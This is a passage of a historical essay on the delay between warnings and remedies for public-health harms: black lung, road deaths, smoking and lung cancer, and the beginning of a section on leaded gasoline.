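In November 2026 the agency proposed a revised rule. *Updated Silica Dust Rule for Miners* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would keep the limit but change the requirements for monitoring, medical checks and respirators, and describes the changes as practical and based on risk. *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (Hicks, 2026) reports that mines would gain more discretion over monitoring, and that groups working to prevent black lung called the proposal an "earlier death sentence". The groups have reason to worry about monitoring in particular, because a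 miner can't see whether the air contains 50 micrograms of silica or 100.

### Why dust was harder to correct than accidents

Doctors first had to agree on what black lung was. They described it in 1831, but for about a century many took it for a form of silicosis, the disease that stonecutters get. *The impact of coal mine dust characteristics on pathways to respiratory harm* quotes a later researcher who called this period "decades of doubt". Doctors made little progress in clearing up the confusion until a large British medical survey was carried out between 1936 and 1942.

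Knowing what caused a disease wasn't enough to stop it either. By 1970 scientists had known for decades that asbestos scarred the lungs of people who worked with it. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* quotes Irving Selikoff, a leading expert, telling Congress that year that the disease was still present "just as if nothing was ever known". China has had national rules on dust disease since the 1980s, but *Comparison of the Cumulative Incidence Rates of Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis* counts 122,333 new patients there between 1997 and 2009.

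The financial pressure that worked for accidents is also much weaker for disease. Suppose again that a death costs the employer $2,000. If the worker dies in an accident, the employer pays at once. If he dies of lung disease in 25 years, the employer could cover the cost by setting aside about $590 today at 5 percent interest. If there is only an even chance that the company will still exist then, and an even chance that the widow can prove whose dust was responsible, the expected cost falls to about $150, less than a railway paid for a death before 1908.

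A federal trust fund now pays many disabled miners whose former employers have gone bankrupt. Its money comes mainly from a tax on each ton of coal, and an underground mine pays the same rate whether its air is clean or dirty. Like the flat insurance premiums of the 1920s, the tax doesn't reward employers for making work safer.

Feedback is also slow. In *Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths* (2025), Mazurek, Dodd and colleagues report that deaths involving black lung fell from 1,002 in 1999 to 305 in 2018, then rose from 370 in 2020 to 462 in 2023. X-rays had shown the disease increasing among working miners since about 2000. Someone tracking only deaths would have thought in 2018 that the problem was still shrinking, though it had begun to grow again about eighteen years earlier.

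The National Mining Association, the industry's main trade group, replies that today's cases reflect dust that miners breathed years or decades ago, and that mines met the silica limits 97 percent of the time last year. It is right about the lag, but this also means that until about the 2040s, nobody can use disease rates to show that today's mines are safe. The 97 percent figure refers to the older limit, which NIOSH has considered too loose since 1974.

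### The four dates

| | First credible warning | Accepted proof | First effective measure | Harm halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling deaths on US railways | 1880s | 1889–90 | 1893 | By 1901 |
| All fatal injuries at work, US | 1889–90 | Hardly applies | 1908–11 | Between 1933 and 1970 |
| Black lung in US coal miners | 1831, or 1936–42 | About 1942, in Britain | 1969 | By the late 1990s, since reversed in central Appalachia |

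Some of these dates are debatable. For injuries as a whole, the railway statistics are treated as the warning because no comparable count existed for other industries. The date when the death rate halved is imprecise because the 1913 figure and the National Safety Council's series don't form a continuous record, but the Council's own rate fell from 37 per 100,000 in 1933 to 18 in 1970. For black lung, the British survey is a fairer starting point than the 1831 description, which concerned the disease in one person and was hardly a warning about an industry.

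Going by these dates, the delay was roughly ten years for couplers, about twenty for work injuries in general, and at least 27 for black lung. For silica in coal mines, the delay has passed 52 years and has not ended.

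## Road deaths: changing cars, laws and drivers in steps

From the 1920s to the 1960s, American officials tried to reduce road deaths through engineering, education and enforcement, and mostly blamed reckless drivers, "jaywalkers" and bad roads, according to the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*. Streetsblog SF's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) reports that in 1933 the Travelers insurance company blamed road deaths on individual decisions without mentioning how much driving had grown.

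Drivers make mistakes in most crashes. Those mistakes explain why cars collide but not why the people inside die, and for decades hardly anyone studied what caused the deaths.

### From the driver's mistake to the body's limits

Hugh De Haven nearly died in a plane crash in 1917 while trying to become a wartime pilot. *Safety in accidents*, a history of his work, reports that he decided in hospital that better engineering would have prevented his worst injuries. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. A person who falls 50 feet lands at nearly 40 miles per hour, so their survival showed that speed alone does not make an impact fatal.

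What matters is how abruptly the body stops, and how widely the force spreads. If someone moving at speed *v* stops over a distance *d*, the average deceleration is

v² / 2d

In a crash at 30 miles per hour, a belted driver who stops over 60 centimetres as the front of the car crumples experiences about 15 times the force of gravity. An unbelted driver whose chest stops within 3 centimetres against a rigid dashboard experiences about 300 times the force of gravity. De Haven thought the body could briefly withstand about 200 times the force of gravity if the force acted across the body rather than along its length, so a designer could save the unbelted driver without preventing the crash. He compared a car to a package, which, as quoted by Scroll.in, "should not open up and spill its contents".

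William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal road-safety agency, turned this into a general theory. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, Haddon argues that energy causes the injury and the car only carries it, as a mosquito carries the parasite that causes malaria. The psychologist James Gibson had reached the same idea three months before him, in 1961. The idea was useful because people could interrupt the transfer of energy at any point, just as doctors can vaccinate children against polio without keeping them away from swimming pools.

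Road deaths needed more research than their visibility suggests. Bystanders can usually see why two cars collided, but not why one passenger died and another walked away, because the injury takes less than a tenth of a second. Haddon reports that people who saw slow-motion films of crashes often exclaimed that they had never understood before what happened in one.

### Haddon's matrix

Haddon divided a crash into three phases and listed what mattered in each about the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. Suppose that on a two-lane road at night, a driver who has been drinking drifts over the centre line and hits an oncoming car. The matrix for this crash, which draws partly on Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, might look like this:

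| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Stop the driver from drinking or from driving home | Better brakes, tyres and headlights | A barrier between the lanes, rumble strips, a lower speed limit |
| During | Get everyone to wear a belt and put children in child seats | A steering column that collapses, doors that stay shut, air bags | Guard rails without sharp ends, poles that break away |
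| After | Teach passers-by first aid | A fuel tank that doesn't leak, an automatic emergency call | Trained ambulance crews, a trauma hospital nearby |

Someone who asks only whose fault the crash was will look at the top left cell. The other eight cells contain remedies that work even if the driver is entirely to blame. Different groups are responsible for these remedies, so a highway department can build a barrier while carmakers are still fighting a rule about steering columns.

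Several modest remedies can together greatly reduce the risk of death. If five of them each cut the risk by 15 percent, and they work independently, the remaining risk is 0.85⁵, or 44 percent of the original. In practice their effects overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) points out that electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, leaves fewer crashes in which a seat belt or an air bag can save anyone.

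The bottom row was badly neglected in the 1960s. *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* cites a survey of 133 cities and towns in which 38 percent had no agency controlling who could set up an ambulance service. On the middle row, Haddon complained that carmakers had spent seventy years designing steering shafts "like a spear aimed at the driver's chest". He calculated that at least one car in five would injure someone inside it before it was scrapped, countering some people's objection that crashes were too rare to design for.

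### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 act

The National Safety Council estimated that 49,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965. That November the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of putting style before safety. One chapter dealt with the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, made by General Motors (GM). The carmakers blamed drivers and poor roads.

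GM also targeted Nader himself. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* says the company's lawyers paid $6,700 for a private detective. The detective's agents contacted almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives, pretending to be checking him for a job. They asked about his politics, his drinking and why he wasn't married, and followed him around Washington for a week. In March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to a Senate subcommittee and said he had not known about the investigation. The publicity helped make the book a bestseller.

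The scandal is often credited with producing the law, but it more plausibly explains why the act was strict and why nobody voted against it. President Johnson had already called for road-safety legislation in January, and he sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, before Roche's apology. His bill only allowed the government to set safety standards for cars. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the subcommittee, argued for making standards compulsory. The Senate passed a stronger bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 371 to 0, and Johnson signed it on 9 September.

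The first federal standards covered belts, windscreens, door locks and energy-absorbing steering columns. Three of the four big American carmakers had started fitting the new columns in autumn 1966, before the standards required them. Haddon cited a preliminary estimate that the columns were cutting deaths and injuries to drivers by 70 to 80 percent, which was probably far too optimistic. Still, the national death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles to about 3.2 in the first decade of federal oversight.

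### Interlocks and air bags

Even with belts in every car, many people did not wear them. Haddon distinguished *active* measures, which work only if each person keeps doing something, from *passive* ones, which work by themselves. He expected passive measures to work much better, and in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring them. The main candidates were air bags and belts that fastened automatically.

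As a stopgap, cars built from August 1973 could instead have an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that engineers designed it to defeat common tricks, such as tying a knot in the belt. Most manufacturers chose this option, and drivers hated it. After many angry letters, the House voted 339 to 49 to get rid of it, and Congress banned the government from requiring interlocks or long warning buzzers. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School Bus Safety Amendments*, President Ford (1974) praised seat belts but called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

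The interlock's failure also hurt the air bag. The 1974 law let Congress veto any such requirement, and politicians had learned to fear the public's reaction. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, counted about 60 official notices in which the government had imposed, amended, withdrawn or restored the rule on passive protection:

- In 1976 Secretary of Transportation William Coleman found the technology workable and affordable but suspended the requirement, because he expected the public to resist it.
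- In 1977 his successor, Brock Adams, restored it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that it could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.
- In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew it, citing the car industry's economic troubles and doubts about the benefits.

The doubts had some basis, because carmakers planned to meet the rule in 99 percent of cars with automatic belts, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. But the agency could have required air bags instead, and it had not adequately explained why it didn't. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued along with an association of insurers, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency. Insurers pay for injuries, so they had a financial interest in safety, and they had lawyers to match the manufacturers'.

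The government issued a new rule in 1984 that required passive protection, and phased it in from the 1987 model year. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate laws making drivers wear seat belts, so carmakers began to lobby for such laws. New York passed the first in 1984, and almost every other state followed. Too few of the laws met the federal criteria, so carmakers still had to provide passive protection, and Congress later made air bags compulsory.

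About one person in seven wore a seat belt in the early 1980s. Belt use reached 60 percent by 1995 and 87 percent by 2014. Between 1995 and 2014, the number of states where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt rose from 9 to 33. Deaths did not always fall as much as the rise in belt use would suggest. One likely reason is that careful drivers buckled up first, while the people most likely to crash held out longest. The economist Sam Peltzman had objected that protected drivers would take more risks, but the Congressional Research Service found little evidence of this for belts.

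Reform could also go backwards. In 1966 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not make motorcyclists wear helmets, and nearly all states complied. Congress later dropped the threat, and by 1979 27 states had repealed their helmet laws.

### Parents against drunk driving

In May 1980, a driver with previous drunk-driving convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked along a road in California. Her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving that year. Cindi Lamb joined the campaign after a drunk driver in Maryland paralysed her baby daughter. Police and doctors had known for decades that alcohol caused crashes, but legislators now had to justify light sentences to the victims' mothers.

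In 1984 Congress used highway money again, this time to make states set a minimum age of 21 for buying alcohol. Every state did so within a few years. In 2000 Congress did the same for a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 percent.

The share of drivers in fatal crashes who were over that limit fell from 35 percent in 1982 to 20 percent in 1997. According to studies cited by the Congressional Research Service, stricter laws accounted for less than half of this decline, and changes in the population, such as fewer young drivers, accounted for the rest. The studies do not isolate the effect of the parents' campaigns, and drunk driving also declined in countries without the same campaigns. The improvement then stopped, and in 2024, 30 percent of American road deaths still involved a drunk driver.

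### Vision Zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted a different strategy, *Vision Zero*, whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Planners start from the forces a body can survive and work backwards to a safe speed. Most pedestrians survive an impact at 30 kilometres per hour, so that should be the limit where people and cars mix. If a road allows head-on collisions, planners should either keep speeds to about 70 or put a barrier down the middle. They assume that drivers will make mistakes, and they take responsibility for making those mistakes survivable.

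Vision Zero rules out trading safety for travel time, whereas the American debate over speed limits has included that trade. Congress set a national limit of 55 miles per hour in 1974, mainly to save fuel, and the limit saved an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year. Congress relaxed it in 1987 and abolished it in 1995. Studies suggest that bringing it back would save 1,000 to 3,000 lives a year, but that the lost travel time might cost more than preventing those deaths and injuries is worth.

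Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 a year in the early 2020s, though the country missed its first target of halving them by 2007. Deaths also fell in other rich countries, so Vision Zero cannot explain the whole decline. The policy is still a useful example of gradual reform, because Sweden took small steps towards a fixed goal instead of waiting to see which harms provoked complaints.

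### The American record

American road deaths peaked at 54,589 in 1972 and had fallen to 32,719 by 2013, although people were driving more than twice as far. Since 1970 the death rate has dropped abruptly four times, each time during a recession, so downturns explain some of the decline.

Road safety improved faster in other countries than in the United States. *Analyzing road safety in the United States* (Oster and Strong, 2013) reports that the country had the world's safest roads before the mid-1960s, but by 2002 ranked sixteenth in deaths per vehicle and tenth in deaths per mile.

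After 2014 American road deaths began to rise. They jumped by 10.8 percent in 2021 to 43,230, the most since 2005, according to Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026). Experts blamed riskier driving on roads emptied by the pandemic, less fear of the police, and more use of alcohol and drugs. But the pandemic reached every rich country, and the American death rate rose much more than theirs. People outside cars have done particularly badly. In 2023 more cyclists died than in any year for over four decades.

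Deaths have since come down. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 39,254 and 1.19 in 2024. Both figures were lower in 2013, when the rate was 1.09 and about 3,900 fewer people died, so neither is a record despite the title. The department partly credits its work with the police, but the quarterly decline began in spring 2022, before the current administration took office.

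NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, down 2.5 percent from a year earlier, and a rate of 1.02. This rate isn't comparable with annual ones, because the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate (1.05) than the full year. Progress may be slowing, since deaths fell by only 0.2 percent in the second quarter. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives a higher total of 18,460, because it counts deaths in places such as car parks and driveways, and deaths up to 100 days after a crash.

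The World Health Organization estimated that 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, roughly nine in ten of them in low- and middle-income countries. Any country can copy seat belts and median barriers, but many of these countries have older cars, more motorcycles and fewer police to enforce the rules.

### The four dates

| | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1942 | De Haven's study of falls |
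| Accepted proof | 1966 | Congress accepts that car design causes deaths |
| First effective measure | 1968 | Federal standards apply to new cars |
| Harm halved | 2008 | Deaths per resident, compared with 1972 |

On these dates the delay was 26 years. It would be over 40 if the alarm about street deaths in the 1920s counts as the first warning, but nobody had yet shown then that people could survive the kinds of crashes that were killing them.

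The last date depends heavily on the measure, and the yearly number of deaths has never halved. Deaths per mile had halved from their 1966 level by the early 1980s, but they had been falling since the 1920s. In an NHTSA study, Charles Kahane attributed only about half of the fall in occupants' risk since 1960 to vehicle technology. Deaths per resident fell to half their 1972 rate during a recession, and in 2021 they rose back to almost exactly that level.

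## Smoking: proving a cause that takes decades to kill

Between 1922 and 1947, recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 to 9,287 a year. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, newly tarred roads or cigarettes. The cause was hard to identify because nearly all men smoked, whether or not they had cancer, and those who fell ill had usually started decades earlier.

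### Asking patients what they smoked

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill began studying the causes of lung cancer in London in 1948. According to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, both men smoked and expected roads and exhaust fumes to be a more likely cause than smoking.

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients from 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases. For each cancer patient, interviewers questioned someone of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases.

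Non-smokers made up 0.3 percent of the men with lung cancer and 4.2 percent of the others. That gap is only about four percentage points, but it means smokers outnumbered non-smokers by about 324 to 1 among the men with cancer and by 23 to 1 among the others, a 14-fold difference in the odds. For a rare disease, that is close to the *relative risk*, the number of times likelier a smoker is to get it than a non-smoker. The male smokers with lung cancer had also smoked more heavily, with 26 percent smoking at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 percent of the other male smokers.

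The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. Their reported smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease.

In the United States, Ernst Wynder, who had started interviewing patients as a medical student, ran a similar study with the surgeon Evarts Graham. Among 605 men with lung cancer, 1.3 percent were non-smokers and 51.2 percent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 14.6 and 19.1 percent of other male patients of similar ages. Graham, a heavy smoker, quit in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

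German researchers had published smaller studies with similar results in 1939 and 1943. English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war, as *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains.

### Following doctors for fifty years

People who are already ill may misremember what they smoked. In 1951 Doll and Hill therefore asked British doctors about their smoking and then waited to see who died of what. They chose doctors largely because the medical register made them easy to trace.

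By the late 1950s, it was clear that smokers died of lung cancer at much higher rates than non-smokers. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, reported annual lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. An American Cancer Society study of 187,783 men found a similar gap in under four years. *The case against the cigarette* gives the rates as 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked cigarettes and 127.2 among those who had.

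The British study ran until 2001. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports on 34,439 male doctors, only 17 percent of whom had never smoked. Those born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died on average about ten years earlier than non-smokers. Stopping at 60 gained about three years of life, stopping at 50 gained six, and stopping at 30 gained almost all ten.

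The early results badly understated the danger. In the 1950s, men aged 70–89 who smoked cigarettes died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers the same age. By the 1990s the ratio was 2.83. The older smokers of the 1950s had grown up before cigarettes were common, whereas those of the 1990s had often smoked heavily since their youth. Researchers could not measure the full effect of lifelong smoking until a generation of lifelong smokers had grown old.

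### Could a hidden trait explain the cancers?

Smokers choose to smoke, so they may differ from non-smokers in other ways. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958), the leading statistician of his time, suggested that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Only an experiment that assigned people to smoke at random could fully rule this out, and nobody could ethically run one. Fisher also objected to campaigns that would "plant fear in the minds of perhaps a hundred million smokers" without certain proof. He smoked a pipe and advised the British tobacco manufacturers, but his objection still deserved an answer.

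Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, supplied one in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *p₁* of smokers and a smaller share *p₀* of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will get lung cancer more often by a factor of

[1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

This factor can never exceed p₁/p₀, however dangerous the trait is. For example, if 40 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers have a trait that multiplies the risk by 100, smokers will get the disease 6.8 times as often. Smokers actually got it about nine times as often, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among them. For the heaviest smokers, the figure was about 60. Even if all of them had the trait, no more than one non-smoker in 60 could have it. *Semiparametric Sensitivity Analysis* (Scharfstein,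 Nabi and colleagues, 2021) quotes Cornfield's group as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

Geneticists eventually found something like what Fisher had imagined. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes variants on chromosome 15 that influence smoking and also affect lung cancer directly. But at a given level of smoking, having two copies multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, most of the ninefold difference would remain unexplained.

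Genes also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that this trend did most to defeat Fisher's theory at the time. A study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked found more lung cancer among the smokers, but it wasn't published until 1996.

Another of Fisher's arguments shows how a long delay can mislead even an expert. Women's smoking had increased much more than men's over the previous 50 years, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men. He took this as evidence against cigarettes as the cause. But women had started smoking later, so their lung cancers came later too. In 1987 lung cancer overtook breast cancer as the leading cause of cancer deaths among American women.

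### The tobacco companies' campaign

In 1953 Wynder and Graham reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice gave many of them cancer. That December the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that anyone had proved cigarettes to be a cause of lung cancer, promised to put people's health above every other business consideration, and announced a committee to pay for research.

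*A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960) puts the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's grants to scientists at about $3.5 million over six years. Clarence Cook Little, the committee's scientific director, had been a respected cancer researcher, and he presented lung cancer as a complex problem with many possible causes. As long as research continued, the companies could call the question open without having to prove cigarettes safe, and journalists who wanted to be fair quoted the committee's scientists alongside their critics.

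The companies' own documents later showed that many of their staff had thought otherwise:

- In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.
- In 1958 scientists from British American Tobacco toured American laboratories, including the industry's own, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer.
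- In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that selling it was the company's business.
- A 1969 memo from the same company declared that "doubt is our product".

In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A former paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson that year, and a lawsuit by Minnesota later forced the industry to release millions more. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

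As early as 1959, Cornfield and colleagues wrote that people would have accepted the same evidence if it had concerned a new product that didn't support "a large industry, skilled in the arts of mass persuasion". Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, quotes the remark and adds that his students were shocked at how slowly society had acted.

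Doctors were an obstacle as well as the industry. Most smoked, and many distrusted statistical evidence. In Britain, Ernest Kennaway's earlier statistical work had pointed to cigarettes but had little influence because of this distrust, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the Royal College of Physicians' 1962 report on smoking.

### Warnings, advertising and taxes

In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco industry could veto candidates for the committee, which made the committee's verdict harder to dismiss. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* reports that in the seven studies that followed people over time, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that compared tobacco workers with the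 general public. People with jobs tend to be healthier than the general public, which includes people too ill to work.

Congress required a warning on cigarette packs from 1966, but it said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law temporarily stopped states and federal regulators from requiring health warnings in advertisements. Tobacco companies later used the pack warnings in court to argue that smokers had known the risk.

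Free airtime for anti-smoking advertisements seems to have worked better. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials had to provide it. Over the next three years, Americans saw many anti-smoking advertisements, and cigarette consumption per adult fell every year. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. Stations no longer had to run the free advertisements, and consumption rose slightly for the next three years. The timing suggests that the ban, on its own, achieved less than its supporters had hoped, though it doesn't prove that the anti-smoking advertisements caused the earlier fall.

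Taxes have a better record. Economists usually find that in rich countries a 10 percent price increase cuts cigarette consumption by about 4 percent, and by more among young people. Suppose a pack costs $8, including $3 in tax, and a government adds 80 cents. Shops would then sell about 960 packs for every 1,000 they sold before, and tax revenue would rise from $3,000 to about $3,650. Finance ministers could therefore support the tax for its revenue alone. Even so, the American government kept its tax at 8 cents a pack from 1951 until 1983, while inflation eroded its value. The tax reached $1.01 in 2009.

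### Victims who had not chosen to smoke

Evidence about second-hand smoke weakened tobacco companies' best political argument, that adults could choose their own risks. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported on more than 90,000 non-smoking wives he had followed for 14 years. Those whose husbands smoked heavily died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those whose husbands didn't smoke.

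Exposure to other people's smoke was difficult to measure. *Smoking, passive smoking and histological types in lung cancer* (Lam et al., 1987), a study in Hong Kong, counted a woman as exposed if she had lived for at least a year with a husband who smoked. That rule could miss smoke at work or in her parents' home. Later reviews generally put the extra risk of lung cancer from living with a smoker at about 20 to 30 percent. Cornfield's argument does much less to rule out a hidden cause when the increase is that small, because a factor only 1.3 times as common in smokers' homes could explain it. Scientists relied more on the facts that the smoke contained the same carcinogens smokers inhaled and that non-smokers' bodies absorbed it. The US Surgeon General accepted the link in 1986.

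The evidence against secondhand smoke was weaker than the evidence against smoking itself, but it had more political effect. Non-smokers were a majority, and someone who worked in a bar or an aircraft cabin could not avoid the smoke without changing jobs. The British entertainer Roy Castle, who had never smoked, blamed his lung cancer on years of playing the trumpet in smoky clubs, and campaigned for restrictions before he died in 1994. As early as 1978, the polling firm Roper had told the tobacco industry's lobby group that concern about secondhand smoke was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

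The restrictions spread gradually. Minnesota limited smoking in many public places in 1975. The US government banned it on short domestic flights in 1988 and on almost all domestic flights in 1990, and California extended its workplace ban to bars in 1998. Ireland made all its pubs and other indoor workplaces smoke-free in 2004, and the whole United Kingdom had done the same by 2007. These laws protected non-smokers and made smoking less convenient, so some smokers cut down or quit.

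### Lawsuits, a settlement and a treaty

American smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid them nothing in damages. The companies argued, as employers had in 1900, that the injured person had accepted the risk.

Mississippi got around this defence in 1994 by suing for the money it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Other states followed, with lawyers and budgets that no individual smoker could match. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states and agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. They promptly raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers bore much of the cost, but the increase also reduced smoking.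 States spent only a small part of the money on prevention. Because the payments depend on cigarette sales, states lose money when people quit.

The World Health Organization's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. It commits governments to taxes, large health warnings, smoke-free places and limits on advertising, and requires them to protect health policy from the industry's influence. More than 180 parties have joined. The United States signed in 2004 but has never ratified it.

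### Who still smokes

About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 10 percent did in 2024. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80 percent of British men smoked in 1950. In 2024, a little under 11 percent of all British adults smoked.

Worldwide, the change is smaller. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.2 billion people used tobacco in 2024, down from 1.38 billion in 2000. The share of adults using tobacco fell more steeply, from about a third to a fifth, but population growth offset much of the effect on the number of users. Tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke.

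Nicotine addiction has fallen less than smoking has, because some people who gave up cigarettes still use nicotine and some young people who never smoked now vape. In Great Britain, adults who vape outnumbered smokers for the first time in 2024, and in Japan many smokers have switched to devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Trials show that vapes help some smokers quit, and vaping exposes users to far fewer toxic chemicals than smoking does. Among American middle and high school students, about 6 percent vaped in 2024, roughly four times the share who smoked.

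### Banning sales to a generation

A generational ban forbids shops from selling tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, however old they become. New Zealand passed one in 2022 for people born from 2009 onwards, along with deep cuts to nicotine levels and to the number of shops selling cigarettes. A new coalition government repealed all three measures in February 2024, before any had taken effect, and said tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The Maldives has enforced a generational ban since November 2025, and more than a dozen towns in Massachusetts have their own.

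The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Bill became law in April 2026 (Partridge, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*). No one will lose an existing right to buy cigarettes, because everyone covered is still under 18 at the end of 2026. The government has already extended its under-18 sales ban to all vapes and nicotine products, as the Department of Health and Social Care announced in October (*Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes*, 2026).

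The campaign group ASH calls the change "the beginning of the end for smoking" in the title of *New year, new smokefree future*. That end would be slow, because in 2040 the ban will cover only people up to the age of 31. A future parliament could also repeal the ban, as New Zealand's parliament did with its own.

### The four dates

| | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1950 | The studies by Doll and Hill and by Wynder and Graham |
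| Accepted proof | 1964 | The US Surgeon General's report |
| First effective measure | 1967 | Free anti-smoking advertisements on American television |
| Harm halved | 2017 | Lung cancer death rate among American men, compared with 1990 |

On these dates the delay was 17 years. It would be 28 if the German study of 1939 counted as the first warning, and 14 if the Surgeon General's report counted as the first effective measure. Cigarette consumption fell in 1964 but recovered most of the loss within two years.

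The share of American adults who smoked had halved by about 2004, but deaths were slower to fall. The lung cancer death rate among American men kept rising until 1990, 23 years after the first effective measure.

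## Leaded gasoline: removing a product its makers defended

Unlike smoking, breathing lead from gasoline was not a choice. For half a century, almost everyone in an American city took in lead from car exhaust, so researchers had hardly any unexposed people for comparison.

### Why General Motors chose lead

In a gasoline engine, a piston squeezes air and fuel together before a spark lights them. Squeezing harder gets more power from each gallon, but if the pressure is too high for the fuel, some of the mixture explodes before the flame reaches it. This explosion, which drivers hear as a knock, wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking.

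On 9 December 1921, researchers at GM in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, would stop a gallon of gasoline from knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that treating a gallon cost about a penny. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. GM, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey later made and sold the additive through a joint venture, the Ethyl Corporation.

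Midgley knew of alternatives to tetraethyl lead. Gasoline blended with benzene or with 10 to 20 percent alcohol resisted knocking about as well as leaded gasoline. In a 1922 paper he wrote that such additives had been "known for some time", but in 1925 he told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only material available.

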